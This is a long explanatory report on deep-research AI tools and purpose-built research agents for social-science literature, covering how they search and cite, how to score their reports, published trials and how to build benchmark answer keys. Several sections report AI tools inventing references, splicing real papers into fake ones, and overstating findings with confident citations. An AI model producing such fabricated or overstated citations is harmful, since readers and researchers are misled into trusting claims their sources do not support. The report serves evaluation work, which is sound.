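# Testing deep-research AI tools against a purpose-built agent on social-science literature

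## How deep-research tools work and how their reports go wrong

A deep-research tool is a commercial AI product that takes one question, searches the web for minutes at a time, reads what it finds and returns a long report with citations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (Xu and Peng, 2025) dates the first to December 2024, when Google added the function to its Gemini assistant. OpenAI and the search company Perplexity followed in February 2025, and Anthropic in April.

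Many of the questions people want to ask deep-research tools are about social science, such as whether cash grants make poor people work less or whether smaller classes help weak pupils. The evidence is spread across articles, working papers and books that use different methods and often disagree, and a fluent ten-page report on it can be badly wrong without looking wrong. Research groups have built their own agents and compared them with the commercial products. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* (August 2025), Aaron Tay, who writes about academic search, reviewed this literature and found that the papers mostly tested the OpenAI, Google and Perplexity tools and differed a good deal in their tasks and grading methods. To interpret such comparisons, one has to know what the systems do with a question and where errors get in.

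### The working loop

A chatbot answering from memory generates text from patterns its language model learned in training, without taking each sentence from a specific document. If the user asks for a reference, the model generates it the same way, so it can cite an article that doesn't exist, with a plausible author, journal and year.

A chatbot with a search function runs a query, gives the retrieved text to the model and has the model write a short answer with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its limit, which is that the model passively consumes whatever the search returned. A deep-research tool lets the model read the results and then decide what to look for next.

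Before ChatGPT starts searching, an intermediate model asks the user clarifying questions and then rewrites the request as a longer, more detailed prompt, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*. The user also sees a proposed research plan and can edit it, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The plan is a list of subgoals. For the question about cash grants, these might be to find the experiments, find their effects on hours worked, check whether men and women respond differently, and look for existing reviews.

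For each subgoal, the model then writes search queries. Zhang and colleagues write this step as *Qᵢ = M(P, sᵢ, E)*, where *Qᵢ* is the set of queries for subgoal *sᵢ*, *M* is the model that writes them, *P* is the whole plan and *E* is the evidence gathered so far. Including *E* separates the loop from a single search, because what the model has already read shapes what it looks for next. As a result, an early mistake affects later searches, and two runs of the same question can finish with different sources.

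A deep-research model may read only parts of a paper. OpenAI's developer guide lists three actions the model can take on the web: run a search, open a page, and find a string of text within a page. A model that jumps to "hours worked" on page 14 of a paper may miss the warning on page 3 that a third of the sample dropped out. After reading, the model looks for gaps and searches again. Google describes the same cycle for its own agent in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, from December 2025. The cycle ends when the model determines that it has enough material or when it reaches a limit. Developers using OpenAI's version can cap the number of tool calls, mainly to hold down cost and waiting time. A report in ChatGPT took 5 to 30 minutes in February 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls*.

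The model then selects and orders the evidence, writes the text and attaches citations. How it attaches them determines which errors are possible. Tay explains one method that almost rules out references to works that do not exist. The system gives every retrieved passage an identifier. The model writes only the identifier after a statement, and an ordinary program replaces it with the full reference. The program also catches any identifier that matches no retrieved passage. Tay suspects that many of the better academic tools do something like this. The method guarantees that the cited passage exists, but the passage may still not support the statement.

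More searching does not close that second gap either. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that research agents inherited search, memory and self-critique from earlier systems, and that none of these guarantees an independent check of a claim or a citation. Self-critique, for example, leaves the model as the only judge of its own draft.

### The products and their models in December 2026

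It is hard to find out which model writes a given report. OpenAI's tool first ran on o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, with a lighter version on o4-mini. Neowin reported that OpenAI moved the tool to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. By late November 2026, OpenAI was telling users only that "the latest models" power deep research and that they could choose an older one.

Ordinary chat in ChatGPT switched to GPT-6 on October 7, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. At the end of that month, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed GPT-6 Sol as the default for paying users and GPT-6 Astra as the model for the Pro setting. Deep research probably runs on one of these models, but this is an inference. For free users in ordinary chat, the release notes list GPT-6 Luna, while the help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

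OpenAI also uses the name "deep research" for more than one product. On September 9, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT Work and to Codex, its coding agent, where the output can be a document, a presentation or a spreadsheet. Developers can also use deep research through OpenAI's programming interface, for which the OpenAI guide still offered versions of o3 and o4-mini in August 2026. A tester who sends 200 questions this way may therefore be grading a 2025 model that ChatGPT stopped using by default in February 2026. The programming interface also skips the clarifying questions and prompt rewriting that ChatGPT's users get.

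Google sells two agents, and its labels are easier to follow. Haas and Tadepalli (2026) introduced both on April 21 in *Deep Research Max*. Google tuned Deep Research for speed, while Deep Research Max uses more computation to search and revise. Both ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro; the December 2025 version had used Gemini 3 Pro. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, includes a date in the version name (04-2026 for the faster agent), which a tester can copy down.

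Since then Google has released Gemini 4. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the strongest model of the family on November 10, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a faster and cheaper one two days later. A third model, Neon, sits between them. All three had reached the Gemini app by early December, though Carbon was only available to subscribers to the most expensive plan, according to the announcements collected in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*. This does not establish that Deep Research uses them. Users of the app may also have a choice of model. In January 2026, paying subscribers could get reports from the "Pro" model, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, so two people using Deep Research could get different systems.

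Xu and Peng's accounts of Perplexity's tool and Anthropic's Claude Research date from mid-2025. Perplexity then used DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, but it may now use a different model. For all four companies' tools, the practical solution is to record the date, the subscription plan, the route of access and any model name shown on screen.

### What a purpose-built agent may do differently

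A purpose-built agent is a research system designed for one field or task. It may use the same language model as a commercial tool, but its designers choose the sources, steps and checks to suit that field or task.

A general tool mostly searches the open web, where pages move or disappear and a press release may rank above the study it describes. An agent built for scholarly literature can search an index of papers that its builders control, so it can confirm that a reference exists by looking it up. The builders can also require the agent to check the papers that each relevant paper cites and the later papers that cite it, screen every paper against written criteria, and record why any paper was left out. They can add checks, such as a separate pass that compares each finished sentence with the source passage it relies on.

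A narrower search can miss relevant sources. Tay notes that the Semantic Scholar index, which several academic tools rely on, has gaps in its coverage of monographs and textbooks, and that policy developments may appear only on the web. The gap in books is serious in parts of sociology, history and political science.

The line between the two kinds of system is also blurred. ChatGPT's users can restrict deep research to a list of websites, and developers using Google's agent can turn off web access and have it search only their own documents. Writers on the subject also draw the line in different places. Xu and Peng left the literature tools Elicit and Consensus out of their survey because they considered them to automate a single stage of research. Two months later, Tay counted Elicit and Consensus's new Deep Search among the academic deep-research tools and preferred such tools to the general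 ones for scholarly work.

### One claim, from question to citation

Suppose a user asks whether cash grants to poor households make adults work less, and the literature includes a trial with 2,000 households in one province. Adults who received grants worked one hour a week less than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from three hours less to one hour more. The economists conclude they could not detect an effect. In the finished report, this becomes "Cash grants do not reduce work," with a link.

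A deep-research tool can first miss the trial when it searches for studies on the question. Economists file this subject under "labor supply," so a model that searches for "work ethic" or "laziness" may not find it. The article may also be behind a paywall, or it may appear in the search results while the model opens something else. A missing study is the hardest error for a reader to notice because there is no citation to check.

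If the search finds the trial, the model may learn of it secondhand, from a newspaper story or another paper's summary. If the report then cites a different article by the same economists, it has the wrong source. The article is real and on the subject, but it doesn't contain the finding. This mistake is easy to make in social science, where a study may circulate for years as a working paper and then appear in a journal with revised estimates.

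Next the model takes a passage from the source. The number in the passage may apply only to mothers of small children, or it may come from a different study that the paper discusses. If the model attributes the number to the trial as a whole, it produces an unsupported claim, which is a claim that its cited source does not back, whether or not the claim is true. The model also produces an unsupported claim when it picks the right passage but puts the citation on the neighboring sentence.

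The error in the example sentence comes from how the tool reworded the passage. It changed "could not detect an effect" to "do not reduce" and generalized from one province to the whole world. The trial's interval includes a drop of three hours a week, which would be large enough to matter to a finance ministry. This is an overstated finding, meaning that the source supports a weaker claim than the one in the report. The other common form is presenting a correlation as a cause. Under strict yes-or-no marking, an overstated finding counts as unsupported, but a grader who only checks whether the trial is about grants and work will accept it.

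The references themselves can also be faulty. An invented reference is a work or web address that never existed, while a dead link is an address that no longer works, perhaps because a ministry redesigned its website. A reader who clicks on them can't tell them apart, but only the first is fabrication. In August 2025 Tay judged the general tools "extremely prone" to inventing references and said they often gave broken links, while the best academic tools almost never invented references. He wrote this before GPT-5 came out, and there have been several generations of models since.

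Finally, the tool has to draw an overall conclusion from the studies. A report can describe eight studies correctly and still get this wrong, for instance by favoring six small trials that found nothing clear over two large ones that found a drop. The conclusion may also be wrong because the tool missed a study at the start that would have changed it.

### Four measures, four different scores

To score a report, a tester first splits it into claims that can be checked one at a time. The tester also needs a reference answer, fixed before the test, that lists the key findings a good report should contain. Suppose a report makes 50 claims and cites sources for 40 of them. The cited sources support 30 of those 40 claims, and 45 of the 50 are true when judged on all the available evidence. The report includes 8 of the 20 key findings in the reference answer.

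| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | cited claims that their source supports ÷ all cited claims | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Citation coverage | cited claims ÷ all checkable claims | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Factual accuracy | true claims ÷ all checkable claims | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |
| Recall | key findings in the report ÷ key findings in the reference answer | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |

A vendor could call this report 90% accurate and a critic could call it 75% accurate, and both could be right, because one may be measuring whether the cited sources contain the claims and the other whether the claims are true. Tay illustrates the difference with a made-up line, "The Earth is flat (Tay 2022)." If Tay 2022 does say that the Earth is flat, the citation is accurate but the claim is still false. Tay's figure of around 80% for the best tools refers to citation accuracy.

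Multiplying citation accuracy by citation coverage gives 60%, the share of all claims that a reader can trace to a source that supports them. Of the other 20 claims, 10 have a failed citation and 10 have none. Only 5 claims in the whole report are false, so at least 15 of these 20 are true, but the reader cannot confirm them from the report. All 5 false claims could be among the 30 with good citations, if the sources themselves were mistaken.

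Citation scores can depend on small scoring rules, such as how testers treat dead links. Suppose a report has 40 citations, of which 30 pass, 6 fail, and 4 lead to dead links. A tester who excludes the dead links as uncheckable gets a score of 30 out of 36, or 83%, while one who counts them as failures gets 30 out of 40, or 75%. A published score is hard to interpret unless the tester states the rule.

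None of the four measures gives much weight to the overall conclusion. It counts as one claim among 50 in the factual accuracy score, so a wrong answer to the user's question lowers the score by two percentage points, the same as a wrong sample size. Testers who care whether the answer is right have to grade it separately.

Length also affects a report's scores. A second report on the same question might make only 10 claims, all cited, supported and true, and include 3 of the 20 key findings. It would score 100% on citation accuracy, citation coverage and factual accuracy, and 15% on recall. It would beat the first report on three of the four measures while leaving out 17 key findings.

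## What tests on social-science questions have found

Published tests of deep-research tools on social-science questions are few, small and mostly from 2025. In most of them, one academic read a handful of reports and recorded an impression, without calculating any of the four measures. Larger studies have tested only ordinary chatbots or tools that help with single steps of a literature review.

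### Haman and Školník's two verdicts on ChatGPT

In *Using ChatGPT to conduct a literature review*, Haman and Školník (2023) had ChatGPT find papers for a review, and about two thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so it generated every reference from its training. Haman and Školník firmly advised against using it for research.

Two years later, Haman and Školník repeated the experiment with Deep Research switched on and reversed their advice in a short paper called *Fake no more*. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, report that Haman and Školník found ChatGPT with Deep Research very effective at finding real and influential papers and now "strongly recommend" it. This is good evidence that searching reduces invented references, but weaker evidence that Deep Research's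 reports describe those papers correctly.

Newer models without deep research still fabricated citations. PsyPost's *Study finds nearly two thirds of AI generated citations are fabricated* reports that researchers at Deakin University's School of Psychology had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental-health conditions. Nearly two thirds of the citations were invented or contained errors. *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2026) tested 400 references from the free versions of eight chatbots in five areas, including the social sciences. Only 26.5% were fully correct, and nearly 40% were flawed or fabricated, although Grok and DeepSeek invented none. If the references were split evenly across the areas, only 80 were in the social sciences. Both studies tested chatbots, so their failure rates can't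 be assumed to apply to deep-research reports.

### The pilot for the UK Foreign Office

The largest social-science trial ran between October 2024 and April 2025 and was published in May 2026. Avis and colleagues conducted it for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which commissions short evidence reviews from a service called Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD). Ten K4DD researchers tried AI tools while preparing 19 products. Fifteen were rapid evidence reviews, which take six days of desk research each. The others were two longer reports that take 20 days each, an annotated bibliography, and a one-day evidence summary.

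Apparently none of the three tools was a deep-research tool. Avis and colleagues do not name them but describe a general chat assistant that used models such as GPT-4 and could also summarize emails, a research assistant that searched for papers and extracted data from them, and web-based software for managing systematic reviews. Google and OpenAI released their deep-research tools during the pilot. The researchers also had instructions not to let AI write any text for the reviews, and they could not upload documents, for legal and confidentiality reasons. The pilot therefore shows how useful AI was to people writing reviews, but not how well an AI system writes one.

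For each product, a researcher filled in a form assessing it on five criteria, and the team then coded each comment as positive, mixed or negative. The counts below were converted from the published percentages, which fit 18 comments per criterion, although the paper lists 19.

| Criterion | What the researcher judged | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | accuracy, completeness, clarity, consistency | 4 | 9 | 5 |
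| Validity | credibility and agreement with established findings | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Relevance | fit with the question | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Verifiability | whether sources could be traced and confirmed | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Speed | time taken compared with usual methods | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| All | | 31 | 41 | 18 |

The validity results were much better than the quality results, which seems odd because quality included accuracy. One possible reason is that quality also included completeness, and a summary can agree with the established findings while leaving many of them out.

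Avis and colleagues report that 50% of comments on the chat assistant's validity were positive, against 44% for the research assistant, but the percentages exaggerate a difference between four comments out of eight and four out of nine. The tools differed more clearly in negative comments, with eight for the chat assistant and one for the research assistant on quality and validity together. This is still weak evidence for the research assistant, the more specialized tool, because the researchers used the two on different questions.

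The ten researchers' opinions of the tools improved slightly over the six months. On a five-point scale, their average rating for quality rose from 2.5 in the first poll to 2.9 in the last, and for speed from 3.5 to 4. In a separate exercise, the team charted each product by how easy the tool was to use and how much it helped. They classed the tools as "ideal" for 4 of the 19 questions, "tolerable" for 1, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for 3.

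Avis and colleagues concluded that the tools helped most when a researcher was first getting to know a subject, and were poorly suited to complex questions with several parts. They explain that officials often ask K4DD about new, under-researched or very specific matters, where the evidence is fragmented and disputed, and that the answers depend on reports from outside academic publishing as well as journal articles. They add that the research assistant tended to return highly cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, and that the chat assistant could draw only on public information. If the best source on a local conflict is a recent report that nobody has cited yet, a tool that ranks by citations will put it far down the list. These explanations are plausible, but the pilot could not test them because it had no set of simple questions for comparison.

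All of these results are researchers' judgments. Nobody counted false statements, unsupported claims or missed studies, so the pilot has no error rate to compare with another system's. Organisations often use user feedback to decide whether to adopt such tools. The Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an app for similar reviews, and the department planned to use staff feedback to decide whether to roll it out more widely.

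The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organization, had run a smaller trial in early 2024 that did include a review written without AI. In the trial, reported in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI and took 117.75 hours. The other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2, Elicit and Consensus, and took 90.5 hours. The government departments that had asked for the reviews preferred the first draft written without AI. The AI-assisted draft needed 27 hours of revisions, compared with 18.25 for the other.

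The two reviews used 20 and 22 studies but had only four in common. Egan and colleagues attribute this partly to the different search tools and partly to the different researchers, but cannot separate the causes. A third researcher working without AI would have shown how much two human reviews differ anyway. Egan and colleagues also noticed errors, such as a statement in Claude's output that a paper didn't cover the UK when a footnote showed that it did, but they published no error rate.

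In the trial's final experiment, the researchers skipped the separate steps and gave ChatGPT 4, with a Consensus plug-in, a 350-word prompt asking for conclusions. They found the output sensible but too general to act on. This is the closest the trial came to testing deep research, and the models it used are now several generations old.

### Academics trying the deep-research products

The direct evidence on deep-research tools comes mainly from academics who tried them on questions from their own work. In *Deep research and open access* (August 2025), the criminologist Andrew Wheeler described asking Google's tool one question, OpenAI's one and Perplexity's two. He found all the reports passable and recommended that colleagues get to know the tools. His results can't be used to rank the tools because each got different questions.

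Google's tool answered a question about measuring stress in police officers and gave 77 citations, which Wheeler sorted by type:

| Type of source | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed article, open to read | 39 | 50% |
| Peer-reviewed article, abstract only | 10 | 13% |
| Open report, such as from a government or think tank | 23 | 30% |
| Web page, such as a blog | 5 | 6% |

Almost none of the articles came from major criminology journals, and many came from journals that Wheeler considers low quality. But he didn't know the topic well and acknowledged that the main criminology journals may have published little on it. The ten abstracts are a concern because abstracts often omit a finding's limits, which the full article describes. The breakdown shows what kinds of sources the tool used, but it doesn't measure citation accuracy because Wheeler did not check the 77 citations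 against the sentences they were attached to.

OpenAI's tool did worse on references. Its report on gunshot detection sensors, which alert police to gunfire, ended with 12 references, most of them invented. Many of the invented ones combined parts of several real papers. Yet the tool's search log contained 32 real links, including nine to the medical database PubMed, five to The Trace, a news site about guns, and four to a local news station in Kansas City.

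Despite the apparent contradiction, this result may be compatible with Haman and Školník's finding that the same product was good at identifying real papers. Wheeler had to ask ChatGPT several times to reformat its citations. If the model rewrote the list as ordinary text instead of copying it from the stored search results, it could have invented references then, even though the search had worked. A tester who looked only at the links would have missed the problem.

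Wheeler asked Perplexity how to correct a convenience sample, a survey of whoever was easy to reach. The tool correctly suggested post-stratification, which reweights the respondents so that groups match their known shares of the population. It also included many papers on propensity score matching, a method for estimating causal effects. Those papers were irrelevant to the question, even if they were real and accurately described.

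The economist John Quiggin was happier with OpenAI's tool. Writing as John Q (2025) in *Is Deep Research deep?*, he described using it for a book arguing that low birth rates are not a problem. He asked, among other things, whether theorists of the demographic transition, the historical shift from high to low birth and death rates, expected population to stabilize eventually, and the answer was mostly yes. He has the tool supply an identifying code for each article or book, looks up every reference immediately, then checks the summary against the abstract or, for a book, reviews.

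Quiggin says the tool saves a lot of time compared with Google Scholar, where his search terms can miss whole strands of a literature as well as sources such as UN reports. His checks should catch invented references and serious misreadings, but not misleading abstracts, which he considers the fault of the people who wrote them, or studies the tool never found. Much of this literature was new to him, so he would have had trouble noticing missing studies himself. He does not say how many questions he asked or how many errors he found.

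In the newsletter Attention Markets, a writer who has published several papers on news headlines asked seven tools which headline techniques make more readers click on news sites. The comparison is undated but probably comes from spring 2025, because the writer calls Claude's web search brand new. Four of the tools were general: the deep-research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and Claude's ordinary search. The other three, Scite, Consensus and ScholarQA, were built for academic literature. The writer compared the reports side by side and ranked them, trying not to know which tool had produced each one. The blinding was only partial, because the writer had copied the texts from each product.

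ScholarQA and Gemini performed best. ScholarQA relied most firmly on academic studies, and Gemini was best at combining studies with industry material. The writer criticized the sources that Claude, Perplexity and OpenAI's tool chose. OpenAI's tool used trade publications and marketing blogs but no relevant academic literature. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for marketing studies and industry reports as well as academic research, although it also told the tools to favor large, rigorous studies.

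Of these tests, this one comes closest to comparing purpose-built and commercial tools on a social-science question. ScholarQA's good result fits the idea that a better collection of sources produces a better report, but Gemini did as well using the open web, while Scite and Consensus gave only brief syntheses. The ranking is also based on only one question and one judge. A judge who has published in a field may prefer reports that cite its academic literature, and the writer did not count errors in any of the seven reports.

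### Studies in psychology and political science

One psychology study measured Elicit's accuracy, but only at data extraction, which means copying details such as sample size or method from each study into a table. In *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (SAGE, 2025), Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues tested Elicit on a systematic review of psychological factors in skin conditions, with 43 studies and 602 data points. They compared the entries from Elicit and from human reviewers with answers reached by consensus. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the humans 86.7%.

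Hilkenmeier and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, but that does not establish that Elicit is as accurate as a person. The difference is about 32 data points, which would normally be significant if every data point were treated as independent, so the researchers may have grouped the data, for example by study.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues also found, more usefully, that whenever Elicit and the human reviewer extracted the same information, it was correct. They propose using Elicit as a second reviewer, with a person rechecking only the disagreements. If Elicit's 81.4% and the human's 86.7% both refer to all 602 data points, both must have been right on at least 68% of them (81.4 + 86.7 − 100), which would leave less than a third of the table to recheck. In a comparison with deep-research tools, the 81.4% is evidence only of how accurately Elicit reads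 papers it is given, since it did not have to find the 43 studies or decide what they showed together.

In the political science paper *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Some of the models could search the web. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gives the main result as a macro F1 score, which averages a model's performance across the possible ratings and has a maximum of 1. The best setup scored 0.90 when the researchers supplied selected evidence, compared with 0.27 without it.

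That large effect favors agents whose builders control the sources. But DeVerna and colleagues supplied the evidence themselves, whereas a research agent has to find it. Each politician's statement also had a single PolitiFact rating to match, while a dozen studies may disagree on a question about cash grants or class sizes.

### Where results from other fields can stand in

Wheeler and Attention Markets together put five questions to deep-research tools, and neither checked a whole report claim by claim. None of the questions concerned education, and the closest these trials came to sociology was policing and birth rates. OpenAI's tool still ran on its original models when Wheeler and Quiggin wrote about it. The few relevant studies published in 2026 concern chatbots, language models or research assistants that helped human reviewers. Anyone choosing a tool for social science today therefore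 has to use evidence from elsewhere, some of which applies better than the rest.

Results on invented references should transfer fairly well between subjects, because a product attaches citations the same way in all of them. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (2025), dentistry researchers compared ChatGPT's deep research with their own PubMed search for papers on dental implants. ChatGPT listed papers that did not exist and gave reasons for excluding them from the review. One was a supposed article on the ethics and law of AI in dentistry, which ChatGPT excluded partly because it contained no primary data. The researchers judged the tool useful for a first look at a new question but unfit for systematic searching. Their result supports Wheeler's finding that OpenAI's 2025 tool could still invent references.

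A test on language-processing research offers more tentative evidence about how the tools choose sources. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025), researchers graded academic surveys of that field written by Google's and OpenAI's tools. Both tools were below average at picking out the more valuable papers, and both used links to Facebook and Reddit as sources. The number of reports was small, but the complaint matches those of Wheeler and Attention Markets, and the weakness could be worse in social science because its literature includes books and working papers. Products also differ in citation accuracy. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a cross-field benchmark, Perplexity's tool scored higher on this measure than Google's or OpenAI's.

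Medical tests probably overstate how well these tools find and weigh social-science evidence, because medicine has a central database in PubMed, fairly standard terms and an accepted ranking of study types. Avis and colleagues similarly contrast health research with the scattered and disputed evidence on development and diplomacy. Some medical tests also measure the wrong thing for this purpose. *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 article on medical AI, describes one in which three tools wrote reviews of oculomics, the study of how the eye shows signs of disease elsewhere in the body. OpenAI's draft was the most convincing, and non-experts could hardly tell it from a human one, but a draft with wrong findings could also pass that test.

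Evidence for purpose-built agents has the same gap. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026), a study in *Nature* found that OpenScholar, an agent built for scientific literature, can outperform doctoral students and postdocs at writing literature reviews. The experts who assessed it came from computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Their assessments suggest such an agent could do well in economics or sociology too, but don't show how often it would overstate a finding there or miss a book that every specialist knows.

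## Choosing the questions and fixing the correct answers

In most of the trials on social-science questions, the testers reported impressions instead of error rates because they had not fixed the correct answers in advance. Fixing them can take more work than running the tools. Published studies often disagree, and the experts who would settle the answers make mistakes too.

### Four kinds of question

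The simplest kind of question is about what one study found, and social scientists have already worked out rules for writing one. SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, extracted claims from social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018 so that other researchers could check them. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce the results of 180 of these studies from data. For each study, trained social scientists wrote a short claim in plain language. The claim had to make sense on its own, avoid statistical wording, contain one relationship with a clear direction, and correspond to a result that the study had tested statistically. For example, "Mothers who received the grant worked fewer hours than mothers who did not" follows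 these rules, while "The grants affected work in several groups" breaks them.

A tester of deep-research tools has to adapt the rules in two ways. Holtdirk and colleagues gave their models the paper, but a deep-research tool has to find it, and a dozen studies may fit a claim about mothers and grants. The question therefore needs the country, the year or some other detail that identifies the study. The rules also leave out findings of no clear effect because they have no direction. If every claim in a test is true, a tool that always agrees gets full marks, so the tester can reverse the direction of some claims and add studies that found no clear effect. Holtdirk and colleagues' three codes for conclusions (support, opposite and inconclusive) work for all of these.

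Single-study questions test whether a tool can find a paper and report its findings without overstating them. To test whether it can weigh many papers, the tester needs questions about the direction and size of an effect across a literature, such as whether smaller classes raise test scores and by how much. The correct answer usually comes from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies.

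Some questions have no settled answer in the literature. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) describes a disagreement over whether the mental-health benefits of cash transfers fade. One meta-analysis, mostly of randomized trials of unconditional transfers, found that small effects on depression shrank substantially over time. Another found little fading, but it also included non-randomized studies and conditional programs. The reference answer should include both findings and the difference in methods that may explain the disagreement. A report that presents either finding as settled is wrong, even if its citations are accurate.

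Finally, some questions have no good study behind them, and the correct answer is to say so. For example, no study can yet show how Mexico's cash program Progresa affected children's earnings at age 50 if they were babies when their families joined. The program began in 1997, so the first of these children will turn 50 in about 2047. A report may offer evidence on younger adults if it labels that evidence as a substitute. In most other cases, it is harder to prove that no study exists. The tester needs either a recent systematic review that looked for such studies and found none, or a documented search by two people.

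Weak evidence is different from no evidence. Manley and Alderman (2025), in *Do Cash Transfer Programmes Affect Child Anaemia?*, reviewed more than 4,000 studies and ended up with 26 estimates. They found no significant average effect on anemia and called the evidence "inconclusive at best," although programs that combined cash with other help did better. A report stating that nobody has studied the question would be wrong. Testers should also mix unanswerable questions with similar ones that do have answers, because otherwise a tool could score well by always reporting that there is no answer.

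### Wording the questions

The question "Do smaller classes help?" doesn't specify the pupils' age, the outcome or how much smaller the classes are, so two tools could answer different questions and both be right. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier benchmarks for often leaving out the audience or the scope, so even two runs of the same model could interpret a question differently.

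Wang and colleagues spent more than 1,500 hours of human labor on 100 tasks. They interviewed and surveyed possible users to decide which subjects and types of task to include, and then hired experts to draft the questions. They gave the drafts to OpenAI's and Google's deep-research tools and asked what needed clarifying, and the experts used the responses to tighten the wording. GPT-5 then broke each question into a checklist of points a report should cover.

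Annotators independently judged every question and checklist item, and a second group recorded whether they agreed. Another round of quality control checked a sample of the results for systematic problems. A third group of experts then resolved the remaining conflicts and made the final corrections.

Wang and colleagues' method for tightening questions is worth copying with one change, which is to get the clarifying questions from a model that isn't being tested. They used OpenAI's and Google's tools to help shape the questions for their test of deep-research systems, and the wording may favor those tools.

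The checklists are less useful for social science because they mainly test coverage. For example, a report would pass one item by giving the size of the US market for business AI services in 2024 and 2025, even if the figures were wrong. Wang and colleagues scored citations and consistency separately, but they had no fixed answers to check the figures against, since many of their tasks require up-to-date information.

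In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had experts write verifiable questions. Each expert picked two or three narrow subjects that they had published on or knew well and wrote six questions, most of which required comparing several sources. Huang and colleagues ruled out forecasts, questions that published evidence could not settle, and opinion questions of the form "is X good?" This rule would exclude "Is a basic income a good policy?" but allow a question about what basic-income trials found on employment.

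### Building a reference answer

The best starting point is a systematic review or meta-analysis, because its researchers have already searched the literature by stated rules. The tester should check that those rules match the question, since a review of randomized trials in poor countries can't supply the answer to a question about welfare payments in Germany. A review that lists every included study is more useful, because the tester can later use the list as an answer key for recall.

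The tester next sets a cut-off date, after which new publications no longer count. For a review, this is the date its search ended, which can be a year or more before publication. A tester who wants a later cut-off has to search the literature from the period since then. The question should state the cut-off date, although a tool searching the live web may ignore it. If a tool's report relies on newer evidence, the grader should check that evidence before marking the answer wrong.

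Two people then code the answer independently. Each records the direction and size of the effect, its uncertainty, the people and places it applies to, and any condition that a good report must mention. They compare notes only after both have finished. Huang and colleagues found in their pilot work that a second annotator with slightly different expertise often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

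When a question asks for the size of an effect, the reference answer should usually accept a range. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026) examined one claim from each of 100 studies, with at least five analysts independently reanalyzing the original data for each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size, and 57% came within 0.20, measured in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Yet 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect. Since qualified people can get different numbers from the same data, a grader shouldn't insist on one number for a whole literature, but can mark the conclusion more strictly.

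The coders should set the range of accepted answers from the estimates in good reviews, before they see any tool's report. A question about one study needs almost no range, because the tool only has to read the number. Holtdirk and colleagues allowed bands of 0.05 and 0.20 because their models had to redo the analysis.

The coders should also record the reason for each decision, with the page and version of the source. Somebody will dispute the answers, particularly if their product loses. Without these notes, the tester can't tell whether a complaint raises something new or something the coders already considered.

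### Results that change with place, version and replication

Many social-science findings are true only in some settings. In *What broad lessons have we learned from 115 studies*, a 2025 summary of their work written for Ideas for India, Crosta and colleagues describe the gains from unconditional cash as consistent across contexts. But they report that each $100 transferred in rural programs raised household assets by about $22, while the effect elsewhere was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain in monthly income was about twice as large outside rural areas. A reference answer on assets therefore needs to say that the gain was detected only in rural programs, and one on income needs to give the difference in size. The tester can put the setting in the question, or leave it out and require the report to mention it.

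Working papers cause another problem when old versions stay online. The March 2024 draft by Crosta and colleagues covers 114 studies of 73 programs and found clear benefits on nine of twelve outcomes. The version revised in April 2025 covers 115 studies of 72 programs and found them on ten of thirteen. The findings changed too:

| Finding on household consumption | March 2024 draft | June 2025 summary |
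|---|---|---|
| Increase per $100 a month, while payments continue | $48.50 | $83.70 |
| Increase per $100 a month, after a one-off payment | $27.30 | $42.00 |
| Does the effect fade after payments end? | No statistically significant change | Yes |

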